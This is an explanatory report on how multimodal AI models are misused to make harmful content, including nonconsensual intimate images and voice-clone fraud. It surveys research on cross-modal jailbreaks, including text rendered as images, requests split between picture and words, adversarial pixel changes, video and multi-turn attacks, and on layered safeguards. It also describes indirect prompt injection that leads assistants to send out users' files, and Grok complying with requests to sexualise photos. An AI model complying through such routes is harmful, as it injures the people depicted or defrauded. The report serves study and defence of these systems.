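# Misuse of Multimodal Language Models to Produce Harmful Content, and the Scale of the Risk

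## What is a multimodal language model, and what counts as misusing its weaknesses?

A multimodal language model is a language model that takes in or produces images, audio or video as well as text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to read a photographed receipt, edit a holiday picture or hold a spoken conversation. Some people also use them to make things that the developers forbid, such as a nude picture of a classmate or a cloned voice asking a grandparent for money. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, which can be part of the model's training, filters around the model or monitoring of accounts. Safeguards sometimes fail, in some cases only because the model handles more than text. But a good deal of the recorded harm involved systems with little or no safeguarding.

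### How the model works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that mix information between them. It uses the result to predict the next token, then the one after that. To make the model multimodal, engineers must also convert pictures or recordings into vectors.

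Most of them use three parts. An encoder, a separate network already trained on images or sound, turns the input into vectors that capture what is in it. A connector, often a very small network, converts those vectors into the kind that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the question as one sequence. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) puts the whole arrangement in a line, for an image *I* and a text prompt *Q*:

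$$R = M(p(v(I)),\ l(Q))$$

Here *v* is the visual encoder, *p* the connector, *l* the step that encodes the text, *M* the language model and *R* its written reply. *M* receives the picture and the words together, and nothing in the formula marks the picture as material to look at or the words as an instruction to follow.

Some recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts a picture into squares 48 pixels on a side and uses a single multiplication to convert the 6,912 colour values in each square into a vector of 3,840 numbers. It converts sound the same way in slices of 40 milliseconds, so one second of speech becomes 25 vectors. The model mostly does not blend sight, sound and text in its early layers. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) fed it 1,000 speech recordings and varied the text and image that came with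 each one. The model's internal representation of the speech barely changed through the first 12 of its 48 layers and drifted only after that. The early layers had in effect learned to do the encoder's job, so the outline above is still a fair guide to these models.

Multimodal models vary more in what they output. In *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) separate models that answer only in text from models that can also return images, video or audio. They describe two ways of building the second kind. In one, a language model interprets the request and passes it to a separate image generator, typically a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. In the other, a single network does both jobs. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small network of this kind, with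 2.3 billion parameters, that generates images and answers questions about them.

The public uses products built around one or more models, and these products have their own safeguards. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, for instance, OpenAI runs the request through a classifier before it reaches the image generator, and a second model checks both the generator's input and its output. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the newer version's protections as having the same foundations.

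Stand-alone image generators such as Stable Diffusion are not strictly language models, but they belong in this report because people use them to make the same abusive pictures. A victim who finds a fake nude of herself online usually can't tell which kind of program made it.

### Safety training

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, and picks up both wanted and unwanted knowledge and skills. Post-training then adjusts how it responds. People write good answers for the model to imitate. They also compare alternative answers, and a second model learns to predict which ones people prefer. Reinforcement learning then shifts the main model towards answers the second model scores highly, which are refusals when the request is prohibited. This training makes the model much more likely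 to refuse requests like those it covered, but it does not delete what the model learned earlier. This is why NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes attackers as trying to recover or re-enable capabilities that the developer has curbed.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce content that its safeguards are meant to prevent. In NIST's taxonomy, the attacker is the system's primary user, the person who types, speaks or uploads a file. A cross-modal jailbreak is one in which an image, a recording or a video carries or disguises part of the request.

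Liu and colleagues give a more formal version. Leaving out an averaging step, the attacker looks for an input *x* to a model *M* that solves

$$\max_x\ S_{harm}(M(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_{tox}(x) < \epsilon$$

*S*<sub>harm</sub> scores how harmful the output is, *S*<sub>tox</sub> scores how harmful the input looks, and ε is the level at which a filter would react. This definition counts only innocent-looking inputs that produce harmful outputs as jailbreaks. NIST's definition is broader and would also include openly hostile inputs that worked. Both definitions exclude plain requests to a system that doesn't restrict them, because such requests circumvent nothing.

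In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, as *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out. A third party plants instructions in a web page, an email or an image. When a user asks an assistant to deal with that material, the assistant follows the planted instructions, perhaps by sending the user's private files to a stranger. The attack also scales differently, because one page with planted instructions can affect everyone whose assistant opens it.

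The terms "jailbreak" and "injection" overlap, and people often use them interchangeably. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to obtain content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. In an injection, the attacker's text overrides the instructions of a user or of the company running the application. Making a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is an injection, even though the reply would violate no safety policy. A disguised request for prohibited content, sent to a model with no other instructions in place, is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override. Brodt and colleagues prefer to treat the two as successive steps of one attack, in which injection gets the instructions in and a jailbreak gets the model to follow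 them if it would otherwise refuse.

A smaller disagreement concerns images and audio. Brodt and colleagues want injections carried by images or audio to be a separate category. Damianakis and Psounis treat an instruction shown in an image as text delivered in a different way, and their scheme excludes subtle image alterations that contain no readable instruction. The choice affects what a dataset of attacks will contain, but it matters less for harmful content, where jailbreaks are the main concern because the user usually wants the output.

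### The harmful content at issue

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes sexual images of real people, made or shared without their consent, as a case where "the generated artifact is itself the harm". Such an image does harm even if nobody believes it is real. Someone who once needed a real intimate photograph can now start from an ordinary one on a public profile. The same image may later be used for bullying or blackmail, so it can belong to several categories of misuse at once.

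Child sexual abuse material is a separate legal and moral category, and here too it makes no difference whether viewers know a machine made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses this material to show that detection tools and labels cannot solve the whole problem. Some offenders are children themselves, and schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to turn photographs of clothed classmates into fake nudes.

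Impersonation and fraud depend on the victim believing the fake. For example, a criminal clones the voice of an executive or a relative and asks for a money transfer. In one study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, people mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Election fakes, such as an invented recording of a candidate, also work by deceiving people, but the damage is spread over an electorate and is harder to trace to any one file. Extremist propaganda aims to recruit or incite, which it may do without deceiving anyone. A model can help by producing more of it, in more languages and formats.

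Instructions for weapons or crime are the furthest removed from the eventual injury, because someone must still obtain materials and carry out the plan. It is uncertain how much these obstacles hold people back. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological or chemical weapon. The danger from weapon instructions depends on whether they are accurate and who reads them, whereas an abusive image does some harm as soon as it appears.

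### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher finds that a model refuses a prohibited request when it is typed but answers it when part of the request arrives as an image. If the researcher only saves and scores the reply for a paper, the weakness has been shown only in tests. Liu and colleagues collect many such demonstrations, with harmful output in text, images, video and audio. These demonstrations establish that a failure is possible, but not that anyone has used it outside a laboratory or suffered from it.

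Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes safeguards being bypassed in real misuse. Members of a group the company tracks as Storm-2139 allegedly used exposed customer credentials to enter AI services, altered what the services could do and resold the access. Buyers allegedly got detailed instructions for making prohibited content, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities. These are allegations in a civil suit, and Microsoft has an obvious interest in stressing how much effort it took to defeat its protections. The case also shows that a bypass can involve stolen credentials as well as clever inputs.

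Misuse can also occur without a bypass, when the system complies with a plain request. The standard example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which altered photographs of women on request. The title of *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of such images on X, is an example of these undisguised requests. Nudify apps also belong in this category because they are made to produce sexual images. A single product can fall into more than one category. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, cites a January 2026 article by the news site 404 Media about a Telegram channel whose members repeatedly jailbroke Grok. A count of abusive Grok images is therefore not enough to determine how many required a jailbreak.

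The remaining case is open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run a copy. Someone generating abusive pictures at home may remove an image model's safeguards or choose a version that never had any. Either way, no company sees the requests or has an account it can close. Websites that distribute these models can still help limit misuse. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Civitai, a site where people share image models, had banned content depicting real people, and called the ban a major blow to the trade in nonconsensual AI pornography. But the ban does not affect copies that users have already downloaded.

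These kinds of misuse need different remedies. Training a hosted model to resist disguised requests may defeat a jailbreak, but it has no effect on an app built to undress people in images or on a modified model running on a private computer. The evidence differs too, because an attack's success rate in tests does not measure how many victims it has. An attack that works in nine tests out of ten may have no victims if nobody uses it outside the laboratory. A chatbot that complies with plain requests can produce thousands of victims without any jailbreak.

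### Why scale means frequency and severity

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2%, or roughly 350 respondents, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, repeats a figure from the child-protection organisation Thorn that 1 in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, or about 6%, reported being victims of deepfake nudes. The two figures describe different populations, so the gap between them does not show a trend. Both measure how many people report being affected, not the number of images, the tools that made them or what happened to the victims afterwards.

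Those consequences vary greatly. Some executives have authorised transfers of millions to impostors with AI-generated voices or faces, while other people have sent much smaller sums to a fake relative, but a tally counts each case as one incident. Counts of fake intimate images can overstate the number of victims, because an abuser can regenerate and repost the same fake after a site removes it. Many files may therefore depict one person, who may also have to prove that each is false. For weapon instructions, the frequency of misuse could stay close to zero for years and still be a poor measure of the danger, because one success might kill many people.

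Data on both quantities are limited. Most of the evidence on AI-generated fakes comes from incident databases, which only include cases that someone chose to report. Victims of fraud or sexual abuse often don't come forward because they are embarrassed or fear further harm. Monthly reports of content-generation incidents in the OECD's database have risen significantly since 2021, but this could reflect either more misuse or more press coverage of the same amount of misuse.

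## Why can an image, a recording or a video get past safeguards that stop the same request in text?

Developers use mostly written examples to train models to refuse harmful requests, and this training carries over only partly to requests in images or audio. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this drop in refusals in *MMAligner*, using 972 prompts from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set with two versions of each prompt, one typed and one with part of the request moved into an image. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83% of the harmful prompts in the typed version and 57% in the image version. Gemini-3-Flash's refusal rate fell from 69% to 47%, and two older open-weight models almost stopped refusing.

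Vagueness in the image versions, which could have made the models miss the point of the request, explains little of the gap. Zhang, Li and colleagues checked this in two ways. They asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash to compare the two versions of each harmful prompt, and the models found the same intent in 97% and 98% of the pairs. They also sorted the replies in which four open-weight models had not refused, and between 83% and 98% of those replies dealt with the harmful request at least in part. However, a model can more easily see that two prompts match when shown both than notice the harm in one of them unprompted.

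### Safety training on text

The same researchers then examined the internal workings of the four open-weight models to test whether the ability to refuse was missing or just inactive. They compared each model's internal vectors for harmless typed requests with those for harmful typed requests that it had refused, and extracted the main direction in which the two groups differ. If that direction controls refusal, shifting an input's vectors along it should make the model refuse even a harmless input.

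A refusal mechanism that the model learned from text still works when the input contains an image. When the researchers pushed 50 harmless image-and-text inputs per model along the direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. The models refused 0% to 8% after a push of the same size in the opposite direction, and 0% to 18% after one at right angles. The researchers then estimated how far along the direction an input must lie before the model refuses, and counted the harmful inputs beyond that point.

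| Model | Refuses typed version | Refuses image version | Typed versions past the refusal point | Image versions past the refusal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 42% | 1% | 32% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30% | 4% | 32% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82% | 50% | 92% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76% | 49% | 89% | 52% |

Adding the image shifts the harmful request towards the region where harmless requests lie, so the mechanism isn't triggered. The image can have some effect even if it hides nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a picture with no content made a model answer requests that it otherwise refused.

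This account has weaknesses. The refusal point differs between typed and image inputs, and the researchers estimated each from only 20 harmless examples. They also could not inspect the internals of GPT-5.4-mini or Gemini-3-Flash, so for those models the explanation rests on similar behaviour. But a second group reached a similar result. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that refusal directions learned from text carry over to images and video, although their strength varies between models and layers. Using them also makes models refuse some harmless inputs.

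The training that joins a language model to an image encoder may also contribute, because it can accidentally remove some of the model's safety training, as Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. In that case, the model has lost part of its ability to refuse. The two LLaVA models, which refused fewer than half of the harmful requests even when they were typed, might be examples, though Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute LLaVA-NeXT's low rate to the language model it started from.

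They retrained the four models to move harmful image inputs past the existing refusal point. This raised the average refusal rate to 99% and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by less than 2%. The small loss is some evidence that the models already had a refusal mechanism that these inputs weren't triggering, since a fix would then be expected to need little change. But enough retraining might have produced refusals even without an existing mechanism.

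### Text shown as a picture

A filter built for typed text cannot check a written request in a photograph unless the system first converts the picture into words. The model can read the request directly because it has learned to read signs, receipts and screenshots. It is also less likely to refuse the request in this form than when it is typed.

Gong and colleagues published FigStep, the best-known early attack of this kind, in 2023 and tested it on models including OpenAI's GPT-4V. It still works some of the time. In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it for comparison in September and October 2026 and counted prohibited replies to 17% of requests on GPT-5.6 and 20% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

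The language of a prompt makes a large difference. Derner and Batistič (2025), in *Beyond Words*, took harmful prompts from a public English collection, machine-translated them into six other languages, and sent each one to three models both as text and as a plain picture of the text. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was harmful, and every figure below is an average over three samples of 140 prompts. The first number in each cell is the success rate for typed prompts, and the second is the rate for pictures of them.

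| Language | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 11% → 4% | 2% → 3% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 1% → 2% |
| French | 1% → 13% | 4% → 8% | 1% → 4% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 5% → 5% | 4% → 7% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 4% → 19% | 2% → 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 5% → 22% | 9% → 29% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 3% → 6% | 5% → 16% |

Pictures got past safeguards more often than typed prompts in 19 of the 21 comparisons. With Llama 4 Scout in English, the success rate fell from 11% for typed prompts to 4% for pictures, and the model refused more pictures than typed prompts. Derner and Batistič conclude that the gap is widest in languages for which developers have less training data. The Slovenian and Czech results fit that conclusion well, but those for German on GPT-4.1-mini and Valencian on Llama 4 Scout don't. Clumsy machine translation can't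 explain the gap by itself, since the typed prompt and the picture contained the same sentence, though a model may handle awkward wording worse when it also has to read it from an image.

A model that doesn't refuse a request doesn't always give a harmful answer. For Slovenian pictures, GPT-4.1-mini's refusal rate fell by 25 points, from 79% to 54%, while its rate of harmful replies rose by 19 points. Combining attacks doesn't always make them more effective, either. When Derner and Batistič combined the pictures with a well-known written jailbreak, GPT-4.1-mini gave fewer harmful replies in six of the seven languages than it had to the pictures alone.

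### Requests divided between picture and words

The meaning of a question like "Is this safe to eat?" depends on the photograph that goes with it, and a harmful request can work the same way. The text refers to something in the picture without naming it, and the picture shows an object that might equally appear in a textbook or a news report. In the formula for a jailbreak given earlier, the text and the image can each score below the filter's threshold ε even though the two together would not. Filters that check text and images separately will miss such a request, however accurate each filter is, because only the combination is harmful.

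The model itself does see the combination, so it could in principle refuse. But it is harder to tell whether the model understands what it sees than the MM-SafetyBench results suggest. In *Dressed in Authority*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) regenerated that test set's pictures with a better image generator and asked GPT-4.1 whether they conveyed the intended harmful meaning. GPT-4.1 rated about 70% of them ambiguous. An attack that uses such a picture may fail because the model missed the meaning, not because of its safety training. The 97% and 98% agreement that Zhang, Li and colleagues reported does not necessarily conflict with this finding, because their check covered the whole prompt, including the words, and the picture in a divided request is supposed to look innocent.

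Liu, Xu and colleagues propose a further cause, which they call visual trust bias. Models learn from huge numbers of journal articles, newspapers and official forms, and may come to treat anything that looks like one as trustworthy, including a harmful request. They found that LLaVA's attention concentrated on logos, column layouts and headings as it began its reply. When GPT-4.1 scored how malicious various inputs looked, it gave low scores to those with such features.

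This evidence is suggestive at best. Attention on a logo does not show that the logo changed the answer. The comparison inputs in the scoring test came from a different attack that uses openly harmful pictures or words, so they would have looked worse even if the inputs they were compared with had no letterhead. The full attack also rewrites the request in milder language, so its success can't all be attributed to the page layout.

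### Small changes to pixels

An attacker can also start from an ordinary picture and alter its pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model's output changes. Researchers call the alteration an adversarial perturbation. Finding one is an optimisation problem:

$$d^{*} = \arg\max_{d}\ p(y \mid x + d,\ t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d\| \le e$$

Here *x* is the original picture, *t* the typed request and *y* the output the attacker wants. The attacker searches for the change *d* that makes the model most likely to produce *y*. The size of the change, ‖*d*‖, is often measured as the largest change to any single colour value, and *e* is the limit on that size that keeps the change hard to see.

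To search efficiently, the attacker needs the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would make *y* more likely, and by how much. The whole gradient can be calculated in one pass, working backwards from the output through each layer to the pixels, but this requires the model's parameters. Someone who can only send pictures to a closed service and read its replies doesn't have them. They could test one colour value at a time, but a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colours contains 786,432 values, so a single small step would take hundreds of thousands of queries. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), describes two ways round the problem. The attacker can estimate a useful direction from repeated queries, or make the image on an open-weight model and then try it on the closed one.

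Jain and colleagues explain that such tiny changes can matter because the pretrained encoder has the same sensitivity to them that researchers had already found in image classifiers. The encoder then passes the distorted vectors to the language model. Images also give an attacker far more options than text does. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that a 20-token text attack has at most about 10<sup>100</sup> possible forms, while the number of possible images at the size above has roughly two million digits.

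Two groups showed in 2023 that the method worked. Carlini and colleagues used altered images to make MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter produce toxic text. Qi and colleagues found that a single image could make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Both groups used open-weight models, and according to Schaeffer and colleagues, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter had no safety training after the image encoder was attached.

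### Do altered images work on closed models?

If an image made on an open-weight model also works on a closed one, which researchers call transfer, keeping the closed model's parameters secret protects it much less. Researchers had good reason to expect transfer, because image classifiers were known to share weaknesses and, in 2023, Zou and colleagues had used open-weight models to find strings of text that also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

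Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the same effect with images and mostly did not find it. They tested more than 40 open-weight models with different encoders, language models and training data. An image optimised against one model always jailbroke that model, and an image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight with about the same effort. The images had almost no effect on other models, whether or not those models shared an encoder or a language model with the ones attacked.

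Images made to attack one model transferred only to nearly identical models, which began from the same parameters and trained on overlapping data. On those models, an image raised the score for harmful and useful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images optimised against eight models nearly identical to the target came close to the maximum score. But transfer stopped altogether if the models also differed in whether developers had trained the connector separately before the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that, because there are so many possible pictures, the optimiser can always find one that suits the quirks of the models it is given, and does not need to find one that exploits anything they share with other models. They said they were not claiming that transfer attacks do not exist, and they tested no closed models.

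Schaeffer and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if Claude 3 Opus, acting as judge, found the reply both harmful and of practical use to someone with bad intentions, and only if the image did better than an ordinary picture would. In an earlier paper, Niu and colleagues had counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal as successful transfer, which would include nonsense. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent that paper's showcase prompt to the same model without any image, they got nearly the same harmful answer.

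Later papers report much more transfer. In *Defense-to-Attack* (2025), images made on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP raised the attack success rate on Gemini from 5% to between 45% and 50% on one set of requests, and from about 1% to between 50% and 57% on MM-SafetyBench. The starting figures are for what the paper calls a vanilla attack. On another set of requests, an older method that manipulates both words and pictures reached 50% to 53%, compared with 51% to 58% for the new one, so it is hard to tell how much the altered pixels add to an already good attack.

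In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier failures to overfitting, which is close to what Schaeffer and colleagues had suspected. Their method limits the kinds of pattern the optimiser can use and rewards replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. They report that an image made on a single model works on others. They tested it on six open-weight models and three closed ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), and the closed models are all small or old. The image is a pattern on a blank background, not a faint change to a photograph. The method steers the pattern towards recognisable structures such as letters and shapes, so what transfers may be nearer to visible content than to invisible noise.

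In the most recent result, against stronger models, Zhang, Hu and colleagues made jailbreak images on Qwen3-VL-8B and reported success rates of 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 as the judge. But they guided the search for these images with small classifiers trained on how each target had responded to earlier jailbreak images. In tests on two open-weight targets, leaving out one of the classifiers cut success from 70% to 39% on InternVL3.5 and from 79% to 56% on Gemma 3. A rival method called FORCE, which instead tries to reduce an image's dependence on features peculiar to one model, reached 66% and 75% on the same two targets, so transfer between recent open-weight models seems possible without such classifiers.

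The averages for the closed models also mix very different kinds of request, and answering some of them, such as requests for investment tips, arguably does little harm. On GPT-5.6 the rate was 60% for financial advice and 56% for legal opinions, but 21% for illegal activity and 27% for hate speech.

| Study | Images made on | Tried on | Success compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | One open-weight model, or groups of up to eight | More than 40 open-weight models | An ordinary image |
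| *Defense-to-Attack* | LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP | Gemini | A "vanilla" attack and an older combined attack |
| Cui and colleagues | One open-weight model | Six open-weight and three closed models | Earlier image attacks |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B, guided by the target's past responses | GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FigStep |

These results conflict less than they appear to. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the plain form of the optimisation produces images that work on one model and hardly any other. Wang, He and colleagues tested this independently in *Breaking Multimodal LLM Safety via Video-Driven Prompting*, a paper for the computer-vision conference CVPR 2026. They tried the 2023 image by Qi and colleagues on newer models. It did no better than a clean picture on GPT-4.1-nano (1.3% in both cases) and produced one harmful reply in 160 attempts on Gemini-2.5-Flash.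 The later papers changed the optimisation, or gave it information about the target, and had more success. It is now hard to argue that closed models are safe from images made using other models. It remains unclear how much of the reported success comes from small pixel changes rather than from the accompanying words, visible patterns or prior probing of the target, because these papers mostly compare one attack with another and not with the same request beside an unaltered picture.

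### Video and sound

Models process a video largely as a series of pictures, but Wang and colleagues suspected that safeguards work less well on video than on pictures, because developers have less video for safety training and find it harder to train on. They tested 2,000 harmful requests covering 16 safety policies on three open-weight models, and a sample of 160 on GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash to limit the cost. They used LLaMA-Guard-3, a model built to classify unsafe text, to assess the replies.

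FigStep's pictures of text succeeded 25.9% of the time on average across the five models. Repeating the same pictures as the frames of a short video raised the rate to 28.6%. Videos with varied frames, which the researchers selected to resemble harmless ones, reached 36.4%. Using the varied video instead of the plain picture raised the rate most on Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 14.4% to 30%. The rate rose from 22.5% to 33.8% on GPT-4.1-nano, by about the same amount on two of the open-weight models, and barely at all on the third.

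The proposed cause resembles the one that Zhang, Li and colleagues found for pictures. In the internal vectors of two Qwen models, harmful videos were closer to harmless videos than harmful pictures were to harmless pictures, and the closer an input was to harmless ones, the less likely the model was to begin a refusal. Varied frames seem to matter because the models treat a video that never changes much like a picture. When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether they were looking at a picture or a video, varied frames made "video" a more likely answer. Unlike Zhang, Li and colleagues, they did not manipulate the internal vectors directly, so their evidence is correlational.

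Their results only partly support their broader claim that video is the weaker channel. When they turned six kinds of picture into still videos, the average success rate rose for three kinds and fell for the other three, always by less than three points. The evidence for an advantage from varied videos is stronger, but its size also depends on the judge. On Qwen2-VL, the varied videos beat the plain picture by 12 points with LLaMA-Guard as the judge, and by between six and seven with GPT-4o-mini.

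Much less is known about sound. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses in multimodal models, of which 58 involved images or video (four dealt specifically with video) and only nine involved audio. They left out papers that had not passed peer review, so the true totals are higher, but the imbalance is clear. In principle, the causes described above should also apply to recordings. A filter for typed text can't examine speech unless the system transcribes it, and researchers had shown by 2018 that small changes to a sound wave could fool speech-recognition systems. An audio encoder may bring the same weakness into a multimodal model. There are too few studies to tell whether recordings are less of a problem than images or have just been studied less.

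### Long conversations

A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. An attacker can therefore split a request across several messages, as well as between words and pictures, so that no single message has to look alarming. By the time the harmful part arrives, the model has already responded to the picture and gone along with the direction of the discussion.

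Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested this with three-turn conversations about MM-SafetyBench pictures, each beginning with a harmless question. The success rate rose between the second and third turns on all five models they tried, reaching 91.5% on the smaller of two LLaVA models, 82.3% on Gemini-2.0-Flash and 77.3% on GPT-4o. Two other models scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if either score was at least 4. This rule tends to produce higher success rates than requiring both scores to reach 4.

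On GPT-4o, the conversation added about nine points over a single-message attack that scrambles the input, which had reached 69% in its creators' own tests. The gain looks much larger against FigStep, another single-message attack, which reached only 20%. Both comparisons are with other attacks, not with the same final message sent on its own, so part of the gain may come from how Das and colleagues framed the request rather than from the number of turns.

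## What stands between a harmful request and a harmful output?

A jailbreak that defeats a model's safety training may still fail to produce harmful output, because companies put further checks around their models. On a hosted service such as ChatGPT, a harmful request has to get past an input filter, the model's training to refuse, and an output filter. The company may also act later against the account that sent the request.

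### One request, step by step

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague to ChatGPT and asks for a nude version. Before the request reaches the image generator, it is checked by a classifier, a program that here sorts requests into permitted and prohibited. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes this early stage as mainly a check on text. It would probably block a direct request for a nude, but it might miss a request that is worded innocently and whose meaning depends on the photograph.

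The model itself can then refuse. It processes the words and the photograph together, but its training to refuse works less well on images than on text. A model can also turn a prohibited request into an acceptable one, as OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to do by reasoning before generating an image. In tests with prompts written to provoke violations, 6.7% of the pictures from thinking mode broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 22.0% from the ordinary mode.

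A separate monitor checks the generator's inputs and outputs. Because it handles both pictures and words, it can catch requests that separate text and image filters would miss. For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI also lists a combined analysis of the uploaded image and the prompt, intended to spot malicious edits. Checking the finished picture also helps when a user disguises the request, because a nude is still recognisable. OpenAI's figures for these checks cover text and images, so they don't show how well similar checks work on speech.

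The last layer is enforcement against accounts. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for patterns of biological misuse, and it suspends some of the accounts involved. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced measures against people who use ChatGPT to look for child sexual abuse material. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the flagged conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

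Account monitoring can reveal a pattern across many requests, none of which looks serious alone. But it often detects misuse after the fact, and closing an account doesn't remove pictures the user has already saved. This safeguard also depends on the account belonging to the person misusing it. In the Storm-2139 case, the group allegedly used other customers' credentials, so suspending those accounts would have cut off the customers too.

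### Edits made in several steps

Image editors let people change a picture through a series of requests. If a check examines only the current picture and request, each step may look acceptable even though the combined result is harmful. Newer models make long series of edits more practical. OpenAI advertises Images 2.5 as better at keeping a picture's details while the user changes its setting or style.

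An output filter can catch nudity in the final picture of a series of edits, regardless of how many steps came before. But a picture edited to show a real woman in swimwear, or a politician greeting someone he never met, may look just like a genuine photograph. It is harmful because it shows something that didn't happen. To detect that, a filter would need the original photograph and some way of knowing whether the person in it had agreed to the change. OpenAI describes analyzing the input images and the prompt together, but does not mention comparing the final picture with the one the user started with several edits earlier.

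Account monitoring could in principle cover the whole series of edits if the user made them all with one service. A user who moves the picture between services leaves each company with only part of the history.

### When a second layer helps

Companies add layers because a prohibited picture has to get past all of them. How much protection each one adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same cases. For two checks, A and B:

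$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\ \text{misses}) \times P(B\ \text{misses} \mid A\ \text{misses})$$

The last term is the chance that B misses a picture that A has already missed. Suppose each check misses 10% of prohibited pictures. If their failures are independent, B misses 10% of what A let through, so 1% of prohibited pictures get past both. If B misses half of what A let through, 5% get past both. If the two checks miss exactly the same pictures, 10% get past both, because B catches nothing that A missed.

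OpenAI published enough detail about Images 2.0 to compare this arithmetic with real filters. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and classed as prohibited 685 of the 3,112 pictures from the ordinary mode and 464 of the 6,944 from thinking mode. OpenAI then measured how many of these prohibited pictures the prompt check and the image check would each have caught alone. The fourth row below is the product of the two rows above it.

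| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Image check misses | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Prompt check misses | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Both would miss, if independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Both actually missed | 3.9% | 12.5% |

In the ordinary mode, 27 pictures got past both checks, compared with about 20 if the checks had failed independently. The prompt check caught 78% of the pictures that the image check caught, but only 69% of those it missed. So pictures that were hard for one check were somewhat harder for the other, although the difference of seven pictures could partly be chance.

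The thinking-mode results suggest a stronger dependence, between the model and its filters. In thinking mode, the model was a third as likely to draw a prohibited picture as in ordinary mode. The two filters failed almost independently of each other, but each missed a far larger share of prohibited pictures than before. If they had done as well as in ordinary mode, uncaught prohibited pictures would have made up about 0.26% of thinking mode's output. The measured share was 0.84%, almost the same as ordinary mode's 0.87%. A likely reason is that the model learned to deal with the more obvious requests, which the filters would have caught anyway, and that the remaining cases were hard for both the model and the filters.

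The true overlap could be larger than measured. The grader is also an AI system, and if it tends to miss the same prohibited pictures as the filters, the count of prohibited pictures excludes the ones they all missed.

### Weaknesses that several systems share

*Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) looked for weaknesses shared by 17 multimodal models, nine commercial and eight open-weight, all from 2025 or earlier. It combined attacks on the safety training, the filters and the image encoder. Five people judged each reply, and a majority judged the attack successful in 58.5% of attempts overall and 52.8% of attempts on the commercial models.

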